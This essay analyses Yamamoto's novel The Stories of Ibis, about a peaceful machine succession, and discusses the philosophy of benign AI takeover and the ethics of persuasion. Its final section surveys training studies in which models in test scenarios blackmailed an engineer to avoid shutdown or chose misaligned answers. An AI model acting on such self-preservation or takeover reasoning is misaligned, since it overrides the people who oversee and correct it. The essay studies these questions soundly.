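# Hiroshi Yamamoto's The Stories of Ibis: a novel of peaceful machine succession

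## The book, its structure and its reception

*The Stories of Ibis* is a science fiction novel by the Japanese writer Hiroshi Yamamoto. It came out in Japan in 2006 as *Ai no Monogatari* and in English in 2010. It is set in a future where androids and other thinking machines have their own cities and civilisation, while the remaining humans live in small, scattered settlements. An android called Ibis captures a travelling storyteller and tells him seven tales, which lead up to the truth about humanity's decline.

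Fiction about an AI takeover, in which decisive power over the world passes from humans to machines, often shows a war. In Yamamoto's novel, machines replace humans as the leading intelligence without conquering them, and treat them well. The human characters believe a quite different account of their past, and the plot depends on whether one of them can come to accept another.

### Author and publication

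Yamamoto, born in Kyoto in 1956, began his career as a writer and game designer. In a press release that SciFi Japan ran in 2010 as *4 New Japanese Sci-Fi Novels from VIZ Media*, his American publisher, VIZ Media, credits his early popularity to titles such as *February at the Edge of Time* and the *Ghost Hunter* series. His first hardcover science fiction novel, *God Never Keeps Silent*, made his name among science fiction fans and was nominated for the Japan SF Award. He also edited anthologies of classic science fiction.

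At the time of the press release, Yamamoto was president of To-Gakkai, a group of tongue-in-cheek "experts" on the occult known in English as the Academy of Outrageous Books. The Japan Times' *One man's theory, another's laugh* (2008) reported that it had roughly 130 members, from scientists and writers to Shinto priests and fortune-tellers. They cover conspiracy theories, UFOs and pseudoscience. Yamamoto told the newspaper that he had learned a great deal from checking whether books on these subjects were accurate, and he treated the books as examples of what a writer should avoid. This hobby fits his novel, which is about a man raised on a mistaken history.

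Kadokawa Shoten published the Japanese edition in 2006 as a 465-page hardcover, according to the entry *アイの物語* on the bibliographic website Author Wars. That November the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, the club that runs the Japan SF Grand Prize, named it one of five candidates for the year's award. The prize is open to films, animation and manga as well as novels, and the other candidates included Mamoru Hosoda's animated film *The Girl Who Leapt Through Time* and a manga by Moto Hagio, as ComiPress reported in *"Toki wo Kakeru Shoujo" Nominated for the 27th Japan SF Grand Prize* (2006). Author Wars lists the nomination but no win. Yamamoto later won the Seiun Award, which members of Japan's annual science fiction convention vote on, for other works. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Seiun Award* lists him as the winner of the novel prize in 2011 and a joint winner of the short story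 prize in 2016.

Haikasoru, a VIZ imprint less than a year old, released the English edition, translated by Takami Nieda, on 20 April 2010. English readers had long had very little Japanese science fiction in prose. For the period before the 1990s, SF Encyclopedia's entry *Japan* lists only a couple of works by Shinichi Hoshi and Sakyō Komatsu, one anthology, and scattered books by mainstream authors such as Kōbō Abe. VIZ, a San Francisco company whose main business was manga, announced Haikasoru (the name means "High Castle") as the first North American imprint devoted to Japanese science fiction. In the launch announcement, which SciFi Japan carried as *VIZ Media Launches New Imprint HAIKASORU for Acclaimed Japanese Science Fiction Novels*, VIZ promised twelve books a year, starting with four in the summer of 2009.

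Haikasoru's editor, Nick Mamatas, recalled in *Three Years* (2011) that the imprint had launched during a global economic crisis with no authors whom English-speaking readers already knew. He also had to counter the impression that it was another line of "light novels", the short, often serialised books for young readers that Japanese publishers tie to media franchises. That impression had some basis in VIZ's back catalogue. The earlier novels listed in Egan Loo's *Viz Starts Haikasoru Novel Imprint for Sci-Fi, Fantasy* (2009) include books linked to *Naruto*, *Death Note* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*.

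Haikasoru lasted ten years in this form. Locus' *Haikasoru on Hiatus* (2019) reported that the imprint would stop after a last release on 19 November 2019, and that its editor-in-chief, Masumi Washington, was taking a break from buying new books. The novelist Silvia Moreno-Garcia reviewed one of its final titles in *In 'Automatic Eve,' Steampunk Meets 'Blade Runner'* (2019). She admired the list but wrote that most American fans of speculative fiction had ignored it. She thought its biggest hit was probably *All You Need Is Kill*, which became the Tom Cruise film *Edge of Tomorrow*.

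### The frame story

In the frame story, Ibis and the storyteller talk between the tales. Greg Gbur, a physics professor, described its world in *The Stories of Ibis, by Hiroshi Yamamoto*, a 2018 review on his blog, Skulls in the Stars. Human civilisation has collapsed, and the survivors get by in small communities that regularly raid the androids' supply trucks and warehouses. They have never forgiven the machines for a rebellion so long ago that it is almost legend. The narrator is one of the people who make a living by walking from village to village telling stories of humanity's lost glory, some of them invented.

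Ibis intercepts him on one of his journeys and, as Gbur puts it, "basically" captures him. Kathryn Hemmann, who teaches Japanese fiction at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in a 2010 review, *The Stories of Ibis*, that Ibis had been searching for this particular man, that he is wounded in the encounter, and that she reads fiction to him while he recovers. She chooses fiction because he, like everyone in the settlements, has grown up with warnings against machine propaganda and would reject any history an android offered him. She admits that she has a purpose in telling him stories but refuses to say what it is.

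Short chapters marked "Intermission" separate the tales, and in them Ibis and her listener discuss the story he has just heard. Hemmann notes that their relationship slowly changes and deepens during these conversations. Qi Miao, then a first-year student of Japanese at Nanjing University, compared this structure to the *Thousand and One Nights* in the essay *AI とともに歩む* ("Walking with AI"). In Yamamoto's novel, however, the storyteller has all the power and the listener needs reassurance, whereas Scheherazade tells stories because the king can have her killed.

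Ibis does not reveal her purpose, so the reader begins each tale knowing about as much as the storyteller and has to guess what the tale is for. VIZ used this puzzle to advertise the book, asking in the press release what Ibis's real intentions were and what the apparently unconnected tales meant.

### The seven tales

The English edition is a fix-up, science fiction readers' term for a novel made from existing stories with new material added around them. Author Wars' entry for *The Stories of Ibis* gives the following record of where each tale first appeared.

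| Tale | First appearance |
|---|---|
| "The Universe on My Hands" | *SF Japan*, Winter 2003 |
| "A Romance in Virtual Space" | *Game Quest*, May 1997 |
| "Mirror Girl" | *SF Online*, March 1999 |
| "Black Hole Diver" | *The Sneaker*, October 2004 |
| "A World Where Justice is Just" | *The Sneaker*, June 2005 |
| "The Day Shion Came" | New to the book |
| "AI's Story" | New to the book |

Reviewers disagree on the number of stories. Hemmann counted eight, six short and two long. Gbur, Qi and the publisher, VIZ, all count seven, which matches the list above, and the publisher's count is the better one to use. Gbur also gets the dates slightly wrong, being impressed that the stories fit together so well when five of them had appeared "over a decade" before the novel. On the dates given here, the oldest preceded it by about nine years and the most recent by about one. Yamamoto may well have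 had the book in mind by the time he wrote the later magazine stories, though the dates alone don't prove it.

"The Universe on My Hands" is the first story in the sequence. Its characters know each other only through a role-playing website with a *Star Trek* theme, and when one of them is in danger of suicide, the others try to save their friend in real life. In the first sentence, a detective in a gray coat arrives at the narrator's door just as a shuttlecraft lands on a mining base. Gbur spent several pages working out what was going on and thought the confusion was deliberate. Going by Hemmann's summary, the detective presumably belongs to the real world and the shuttlecraft to the game. A reader who hasn't seen the summary has to treat both as equally real for a while, much as the players do.

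VIZ described all seven tales as stories of "human/android interaction", but this one does not fit the description very well. Hemmann mentions no machine mind in it. The story supplies an idea the rest of the book needs, that people can form real attachments inside an invented world and that those attachments can make them act outside it. Anyone who accepts this about strangers on a website is partway to accepting it about a person who is software. Hemmann took the theme of the whole collection to be the reality of virtual reality and, by extension, the power of fiction.

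The short tales that follow, which Yamamoto wrote for three magazines over eight years, vary a good deal. Hemmann classed one as hard science fiction, which relies on real physics and engineering, and another as strongly influenced by anime, and placed the others more or less in the present day. Each tale concerns artificial intelligence or the reality of an imaginary world.

"The Day Shion Came", which runs to about a hundred pages, follows several tales about imaginary worlds and shows a machine mind developing through ordinary work. Shion is a care robot whose programming contains a kernel of artificial intelligence. A young nurse has the job of training it, and the two do the rounds together at a home for the elderly. Hemmann said that the robot clichés in the story are not the ones a reader would suspect, and that Yamamoto reworks them in surprising ways. Hemmann also suggested the name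 "science fictional realism" for a story so fantastic and so mundane.

The closing tale, "AI's Story", is Ibis's own. It is about as long as the one before it and explains the history of the storyteller's world, connecting the frame story to the tales. Its title is nearly a literal translation of the book's Japanese title, in which "Ai" is spelled phonetically. The sound is both the first part of Ibis's name in Japanese (*Aibisu*) and the Japanese word for love, a pun lost in the English title. In this tale the machines talk to each other in their own language. Hemmann declined to try describing it and had no idea how Nieda had translated it so well.

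Gbur distinguished six tales that Ibis presents openly as fiction from a last one that reveals the secret of humanity's fall. The order matters because the storyteller would have heard the last tale as propaganda if Ibis had begun with it. By the time she reaches it, he has spent days thinking about virtual friendships and a robot learning to nurse, and arguing with her about them. Yamamoto wrote the intermissions and two of the tales specially for the book, and those two tales do the most to show the machines' side. The older stories contribute the theme, and most of what connects them is in the new material.

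Gbur saw the same method in *MM9*, another Yamamoto novel, about a department of Japan's meteorological agency that deals with giant monsters. The novel's chapters look like separate cases until the last one connects them. Gbur thought *The Stories of Ibis* used the method better.

### Reception

Both English-language reviews are warm, but they describe the book rather differently. Hemmann read it as young adult fiction, and was already tired of that genre's conventions in both Japan and America. Hemmann praises the clear prose and a forward-driven plot that does not neglect the characters, calls the book "overwhelmingly utopian", and likes the first of the short tales best. The young adult label is close to the light-novel label that Mamatas was trying to shake off, but Hemmann meant it as a compliment and thought adults would enjoy the book too.

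Gbur read it as a novel of ideas. He moved it to the front of a long queue of books because he wanted to write about it the day after finishing it. He had expected a story about a dying humanity to depress him, but he found it optimistic. He called it a love letter to video games and their power to teach people, which he connected with Yamamoto's first career. Gbur has also written popular science books on invisibility and falling cats, according to Skepticon's page *Greg Gbur*, so he may be unusually receptive to a story that starts with two incompatible worlds in one sentence.

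The only complaint, which Hemmann reports second-hand from a short review in *Neo* magazine, is that the two long tales at the end unbalance the book. The page counts support this, since the two tales run to about a hundred pages each and fill nearly half of the 423-page volume, after a run of stories of barely thirty pages apiece. Hemmann disagreed that this was a fault and compared the short tales to an appetiser before the main course. The length seems justified by what the last two tales have to do, though a reader who picked up the book for its short stories could reasonably feel that it had turned into something else.

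Two enthusiastic bloggers and one reported complaint are weak evidence of how English-speaking readers in general received the novel. Both bloggers chose the book themselves, eight years apart, and the imprint that published it never reached a large audience.

The book has stayed in print longer in China. New Star Press issued an edition in July 2023 under the title *艾比斯之梦* ("The Dream of Ibis"), and Xia Sang wrote in a review for the magazine *Xinmin Weekly*, *AI认识到人类的缺陷* (2023) ("AI recognises humanity's defects"), that publishers there had reissued the novel repeatedly. It has also drawn some academic attention, and Qi's bibliography includes a 2023 Chinese journal article on it. Qi admired the novel's gentleness and its picture of humans and machines flourishing together, and compared it with Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, another story about an artificial companion.

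Xia's reading is much darker than any of these. Xia finds contempt for humanity under the book's kindly surface, and argues that the book gets its force from judging people extremely harshly while worshipping AI just as extremely. Xia also finds sincere optimism in it about humans and AI living side by side. According to Xia, many critics accuse Yamamoto of prettifying a world where machines keep humans in captivity, a charge Xia rejects.

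## What the novel means by a benign takeover

The takeover in Yamamoto's novel is a benign succession, in which machines come to power peacefully and then treat people kindly. The term excludes machines that conquer people and later govern them kindly, as well as machines that take power peacefully and then torment people.

A peaceful takeover differs from rule by consent, in which people have agreed to be ruled and can withdraw their agreement. The people in the settlements have agreed to nothing.

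Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Luck (2024) quotes in *Freedom, AI and God*, calls interference paternalistic when the person interfering follows their own idea of your interests and discounts your idea as inferior. Machines that decided where people could live, for their own good, would be paternalistic even if they had come to power gently. Ibis falls somewhere between that and leaving people alone. She captures a man who wants nothing to do with androids, and on Gbur's reading she does it to lead him to enlightenment.

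### Two accounts of the fall

People in the settlements say that the machines rebelled and brought humanity down. Gbur leaves the true history for readers to discover, but Xia reveals part of it, writing that humans killed AIs with great cruelty, shut themselves off and chose to live inside lies. They are now coming to an end in their own way, and the machines keep them company.

If so, the settlers have largely mistaken the victim for the aggressor. The reversal may not be complete, since Xia also lists rebels against humanity among the book's AIs, along with carers and companions for people drifting through space. Ibis's history also has an obvious weakness because it comes from the side that won, and a man who grew up on stories of a rebellion would be right to want more evidence than her word.

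### The argument from human flaws

Between them, Xia and Qi report enough of Yamamoto's case to set it out in steps:

1. Human reasoning is faulty by nature.
2. The machines do not share these faults.
3. The machines keep an old moral rule, which is not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself.
4. So the rise of the machines is no disaster for humans.

The bluntest version of the claim about human reasoning is a line Xia quotes from the Chinese edition, that humans are all Alzheimer's patients. The metaphor is kinder than it sounds. People with dementia may do terrible things without being wicked, because they cannot see what has gone wrong with their own thinking. The metaphor would therefore excuse the people who killed the AIs, even while condemning the killing.

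The dementia metaphor also depends on two assumptions that Xia does not discuss. Someone with advanced dementia usually needs another person to manage their affairs, so a reader who accepts the diagnosis has partly accepted a guardian before anyone has argued for one. Dementia is also a decline from healthy thinking. If every human has it, the healthy mind used for comparison must belong to someone else, so the claim about humans already includes the claim about the machines.

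Another reason to be careful comes from *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people come to welcome humanity's replacement by AI. It puts talk of human cruelty and irrationality first among the ideas that make the prospect seem less tragic, since losing a bad state of things is less dreadful. The essay sets aside whether such ideas are true, and one commenter objected that it psychologised its opponents before answering them. That objection seems fair. There is plenty of historical evidence that people are cruel and irrational, whoever finds the thought comforting, but it doesn't follow that anyone else would do better.

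Xia has a reservation about the book's hopeful future, in which humans and AI cannot understand each other but can live together. This future depends on an unstated condition, that humans are imperfect and AI is perfect, so coexistence amounts to AI making up for what humans lack. Xia thinks that Yamamoto, after describing humanity's defects so fully, projected all his ideals onto AI as a kind of "future Buddha", a saviour who has not yet come.

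Gbur was reminded of an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that describes projection in the opposite direction. Chiang argued that when Silicon Valley executives fear a ruthless AI, they are imagining their own business practices in a machine. Both diagnoses could be correct, and if so, neither the ruthless AI nor the saviour is a good guide to how a real machine would behave.

The machines that exist so far do not support the idea that a mind would be free of human faults just because it isn't human. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, cite work by Cheung and colleagues, who found that language models making moral decisions show amplified human biases. One is omission bias, which means judging harm caused by inaction more lightly than harm caused by action. Rewording a yes-or-no question could also flip a model's decision. This isn't very surprising,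 since language models learn from human writing. A novelist is still free to imagine machines of another kind.

### Intelligence and morals

Yamamoto's machines are both cleverer and kinder than people, but their intelligence may not explain their kindness. The standard objection to that explanation is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might have the goal of looking after people, or it might have a goal to which people are irrelevant.

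*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that such a complete separation is unrealistic. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, because both served survival and growth, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may well be true of organisms, but it does little to support Yamamoto's idea of a benign takeover. If a machine's values developed alongside its intelligence in the same way, they would presumably serve the machine's own survival, and humans would need some other reason to expect kindness.

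A better defence comes from Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026). *Bounded Morality* describes moral problems by their breadth, which is the range of beings that count, and their depth, which is how much reasoning it takes to work out how those beings affect one another. A mind with limited resources has to give up some of one to get more of the other. A mind with far greater resources than ours could therefore take more beings into account and think harder about each. The paper concludes that the moral alignment of AI depends on scaling and allocating this capacity, more than on copying human judgements. Yamamoto's androids would have such minds. But capacity only determines what a mind can work out, and a machine could understand what would hurt people without caring about it.

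Tests of current systems give the novel mixed support. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models came closer to human moral judgements and varied less. But the novel treats all humans as having dementia, and on that view closer agreement with them is hardly a sign of wisdom. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that neither larger nor newer ones reliably stuck to their moral judgements under pressure. Some of the larger models in the Qwen family gave way more readily than smaller ones when users simply contradicted them.

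Kim and Flanigan measured the same kind of pressure on nine language models, using 972,000 responses. They asked each model two-option questions and then told it that experts or a majority favoured one of the answers. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers 40 per cent of the time and abandoned right ones 32 per cent of the time. On moral questions, both rates were 37 per cent, and the models with better factual knowledge were no better than the rest at resisting misleading moral pressure.

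The equal rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Pushing them towards the "right" answer was therefore much the same as pushing them away from it, since both pressed them to drop their first answer. The lack of any trend with ability is more useful. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1 per cent of its correct moral answers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 68.2 per cent, but a tiny Llama model abandoned only 11.5 per cent. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so we can infer little from the figures about the best current ones, and even less about Ibis.

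Intelligence might well improve the conduct of a machine that already cares about people, but the caring has to come from somewhere. Yamamoto may have seen this, since a human nurse trains the robot in "The Day Shion Came." If that is his answer, the machines owe at least some of their goodness to humans, whom they regard as having dementia.

### The machines' rule

The machines in the novel follow an old human moral rule. In Qi's account, Yamamoto asks who we are, where we come from and where we are going, and answers through Ibis that historical records and ancient wisdom have already made the right answer clear: do not do to others what you would not want done to yourself. Many Japanese and Chinese readers would recognise this rule from Confucius. In the passage of the *Analects* that the blog Warp, Weft, and Way gives in Chinese and English, a disciple asks for a single teaching to practise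 all his life, and Confucius replies with reciprocity and this rule. Humans have had the rule for about 2,500 years, so the machines' claim to be better rests on actually keeping it rather than on discovering a higher morality.

Philosophers sometimes call this negative version the silver rule, as distinct from the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* describes the silver rule as a matter of restraint and avoiding harm. It would forbid the androids to answer a raid with a massacre, but would not oblige them to feed the raiders or to stop humanity from dying out.

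The rule applies however the other person behaves. Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, imagines a man called Flanders who treats his neighbour Simpson as he would like Simpson to treat him, while Simpson takes all the help he can get and gives nothing back. Most people would say that Flanders may stop, but the rule does not exempt him. Tapper counts this as a fault, but it helps the novel's human settlers a great deal, because they live partly by theft.

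Differences in what people want are a bigger problem. George Bernard Shaw warned against doing to others as you would have them do to you, because their tastes may differ. Tapper thinks this objection is limited because people have much in common, but accepts that the rule would seldom apply between beings whose values differed radically. Humans and androids might differ that much. An android that could restore itself from a copy might not mind being switched off, and then nothing in the rule's wording would stop it from switching off a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in the cultures where the rule arose, people applied it mainly to their peers and had many shared customs to fill in the details. Androids and settlers are not peers and share few customs.

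The natural fix is for the machines to ask what humans themselves do not want, but the argument from human flaws applies here too. If human reasoning is as bad as Yamamoto's line suggests, what people say they want is the product of an illness, and machines that obeyed it would be following the judgement of patients. If the machines went instead by what people would want if they were well, they would be paternalistic in Pettit's sense. On Xia's reading, the machines avoid this dilemma by accepting human irrationality as it is and not trying to cure it. This is respectful, but it also means that they stand by while people harm themselves.

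### Who checks the machines

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that rule by machines would be objectionable even if they were kind. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow objects to the position of a pet, even one with the best of owners. He follows Pettit, for whom one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to heed what the people affected take their own interests to be. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it, and their ultimate check on a government is the ability to overthrow it.

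The settlers are not free by this test. Neither Gbur nor Xia mentions any way for humans to overrule the machines. The raids continue, but a civilisation with huge cities could presumably end them whenever it liked. Sparrow expects people in such a position to pander to their masters, as dogs do, but the settlers do not. They may not realise how much they depend on the machines' patience.

Luck replies that the same reasoning would oblige us to hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere with us too and nobody could vote God out. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its luxury. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, so Luck thinks the future would plainly be better with one that could and would step in. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that the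 right kind of agent could never overrule us for the right reasons.

This is probably the most sympathetic philosophical case for Yamamoto's world, but it depends on the machines being the right kind of agent, and Luck is not particularly confident that real ones would be. A novelist can make them so, but the characters cannot find out whether they are, because on the novel's own account of human reasoning they are not competent to judge. If the machines were wrong about something important, such as whether to let humanity fade away, only another machine could notice.

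### The captivity dispute

Critics in China have debated whether the machines' kindness is really a form of captivity. Xia reports that the charge uses the word *juanyang*, which normally refers to raising animals in a pen. Xia's reply is that the machines respect the defects humans were born with and accompany them to their final decline, and that humans, with their self-important idea of their own agency, get the ending they asked for. The machines do not invent a heaven or even try to gather everyone into a pleasant virtual world. Xia connects this with the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote in *Gravity and Grace* of obeying necessity rather than constraint.

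This is a good answer to the charge that the machines have built a pen. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow's objection, which is about power, and Xia undermines it shortly afterwards by calling the same path the one the AIs chose for humanity. Humans may be going their own way, or the machines may have chosen it for them. Both could be partly true if the machines saw where people were heading and decided to let them, but then the machines made the final decision.

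Qi sees humans and machines flourishing together rather than a cage. That reading is hard to reconcile with the humans dying out, which even Gbur's admiring review describes. Xia's image of a companion at the end of a long illness fits their situation better. Xia also suggests that humanity's meaning may lie in being a transitional civilisation that welcomes a new form of life.

Some technologists now hold a similar view. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, successionists believe that AIs could become morally better than us and that we should hand the world over to them, even if we go extinct. *Why I am not a successionist* argues against this view with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The essay argues that this would be quite unlike the chimps evolving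 into something better, and that it is reasonable to prefer a future for your own descendants even if the successors would produce more good overall.

As far as the reviews show, Yamamoto's machines sterilise nobody. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objects that the main ways to bring about a succession are force and trickery, neither of which makes it right. Humanity dwindling by its own choice would be a third way. But such a choice counts for more if the people making it know the facts, and by Xia's account these people had closed themselves off with lies.

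## Fiction as a means of persuasion

The storyteller would reject any history an android told him, so Ibis begins with stories that both of them know are invented. Because she never claims the events happened, he cannot accuse her of lying about them.

### Ibis's defence of fiction

Ibis also defends fiction on principle. In a speech that Qi quotes from the novel, she tells the storyteller that, as someone who loves stories, he should understand that a story's value does not depend on whether it is factual, and that stories are sometimes more powerful than facts. Qi explains that Ibis chose the storyteller, who had made a living partly from invented stories, to pass on her tales because they both believe in the power of stories.

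Ibis's claim about the value of fiction is easy to accept, since a tale about friends on a website can show something true about friendship even if no such people existed. Her claim about the power of fiction is more awkward for her, because the settlers' legend of a machine rebellion is also a powerful story and, by Xia's account, is largely wrong. If power were enough, the legend would be as good as anything Ibis could offer. So her last tale, which she presents as history, has to be true in a way that the other six do not.

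People mostly don't seem to discount a story once they know it is made up. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar gave 186 people a story introduced as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake. The story was more persuasive than an unrelated one under all three descriptions. Further analysis suggested that fiction persuades better than a fake because readers become more absorbed in it. This fits Ibis's problem well, because the storyteller would treat a machine's history as a fake, and Ibis avoids that label by calling her tales fiction.

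The fiction label may also make a listener less wary. In *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006) had 392 students read a speech described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. The students examined it more critically when they thought it was real, although the paper's title reports "persuasion parity" between the two labels. The experiments used a speech rather than a story, so they are only indirect evidence about Ibis's method.

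Researchers call absorption in a story "transportation", when a person's attention, emotions and mental images all focus on its events. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) link it to lower resistance to persuasion. They also describe studies in which readers took on the perspective of a character from another social group more fully when the story revealed the character's group late. Ibis does something similar over her whole sequence of stories, starting with human friends and leaving her own life until the end. Green and Appel also warn that people may turn critical when a story contradicts their own experience. This applies to Ibis's listener, whose community lives by raiding androids and who has plenty of experience that conflicts with a tale about a kind one.

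### Honest persuasion or manipulation

Whether Ibis manipulates the storyteller depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes theories based on hidden influence, trickery and pressure.

Ibis is mostly open about her influence. She tells her listener that the tales are fiction and that she has a purpose, and withholds only what the purpose is. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones, and Ibis projects no false intention. Because her listener knows that she is keeping something from him, he can stay on his guard, which he could not do if she had given him a false reason.

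It is harder to say whether Ibis tricks the storyteller. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. An invented care robot is not evidence that real robots are gentle, and Ibis would be tricking him if she encouraged him to treat it as evidence. She can fairly use the same tale to make him consider a possibility he had ruled out. But she also chooses every tale and the order in which she tells them, and according to the encyclopedia, even accurate information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include.

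The strongest case against Ibis is that the storyteller may feel pressure to please her. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who does not really believe in a medicine but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. They count this as manipulation, although the doctor has not forced the patient. The storyteller is a wounded man in the hands of a much stronger android, so he has good reason to keep her happy even if she never threatens him.

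Many philosophers think that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives playing on the emotions in drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. Ibis's tales would fit this example if she performed them in a theatre, but a theatre audience, unlike her listener, has chosen to come and can walk out. Even if Ibis means well, most people think that manipulating someone for that person's own good can still be wrong, and that an honest method would be better if one were available.

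Ibis can reply that plain history would have failed to persuade her captive, himself a storyteller. That justifies using fiction much better than it justifies holding him. He also gets a chance to argue back in the conversations between the tales. Her storytelling is mostly honest, but his captivity makes his agreement hard to trust, perhaps even for him.

Qi writes that Ibis's stories also spread to every community. People in the settlements are free to ignore them, so the problem of captivity does not arise. But they would be hearing an android's stories from a fellow human, and unless he told them where the stories came from, they would not get the warning he had from the start.

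### Can stories shape AI systems?

In the novel, a machine uses fiction to change a human's mind. Some AI researchers are studying the reverse, how human writing about AI changes the way AI systems behave. None of their studies discusses *The Stories of Ibis*, and fiction is only one of the many kinds of documents they use.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it further, in post-training, to be a useful and well-behaved assistant. The pretraining text includes many stories about machines that turn on people. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the idea that a model might learn from such writing how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

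Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of a model acting out a description in its training data. Researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies self-fulfilling misalignment, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. A science fiction writer objected in the comments that fictional AIs misbehave for the same reason real ones would, because seizing power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. If so, better stories would not remove the danger.

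### Three training studies

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, from scratch on different collections of text. Each model answered thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a tempting situation, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned answer. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned answer 45 per cent of the time. Removing most writing about AI from the training text reduced this to 31 per cent. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, at about 1 per cent of the training text, reduced it to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51 per cent.

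These results are less general than they look, because the team generated the extra documents from the test questions, with about 2,800 of each kind per question. On questions without matching documents, the good documents still reduced misaligned answers from 40 to 6 per cent, but the bad ones made no difference. When the team added the bad documents only at the very end of pretraining, the rate of misaligned answers on the matched questions rose to 73.5 per cent.

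The benefit lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining did better than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

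An appendix on fiction is the part of the study closest to Yamamoto's kind of writing. Tice and colleagues tried thousands of public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These did much worse than the targeted documents. The team attributes this to how much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and to the stories' low-stakes situations, which had little in common with the test. Either explanation would also apply to *The Stories of Ibis*, with its role-players and trainee care robot.

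Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had better results with fiction. In its earlier tests, some models placed in invented workplaces blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that Claude was treating the situation as the start of a dramatic story and playing the part an AI usually has in one. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

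The company trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, but because the training combined both kinds of text, the whole drop cannot be attributed to the stories. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation while narrating its thoughts and feelings.

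Kutasov and colleagues think that stories are useful because they can show why a character acts as well as what it does. Another of their experiments also suggests that reasons matter. Training Claude on examples in which an AI only avoided a temptation reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent, but training it on examples in which the AI also reasoned about the ethics reduced it to about 3 per cent. They are not sure what the stories need to contain, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

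OpenAI reported a much less encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. It trained a model similar to its small reasoning model o4-mini on about 340 million tokens (words and word fragments) of Tice and colleagues' documents. One version got the good examples, another got the bad ones and a third got neither. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

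On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly led to similar behaviour, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. The version with good examples did better than the one with bad examples on a blackmail test, but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some freedom of action, their results did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggested that reading about AI misconduct of any kind might make good behaviour easier to learn by making the subject more noticeable to a model.

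### Why the results differ

The studies do not flatly contradict one another, because they differ in three ways that could each affect the outcome.

- **The text.** OpenAI reused Tice and colleagues' scenarios about AIs in general. Anthropic wrote about the character and values of one named model, and added stories that explained its reasons.
- **The later training.** OpenAI left out safety training so that it could isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic trained its models against harmful behaviour afterwards, and found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted. Tice and colleagues used some safety training but none of the reasoning training that OpenAI used.
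- **The tests.** Tice and colleagues' largest effects came from multiple-choice questions close to the documents. OpenAI tried a much wider range of situations, and the effect faded as they became less like the documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later training can undo the effect. The team invented a world of trading ships and trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning crews fairly, then on examples in which following the charter also made the most money. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the team changed 2 per cent of the examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

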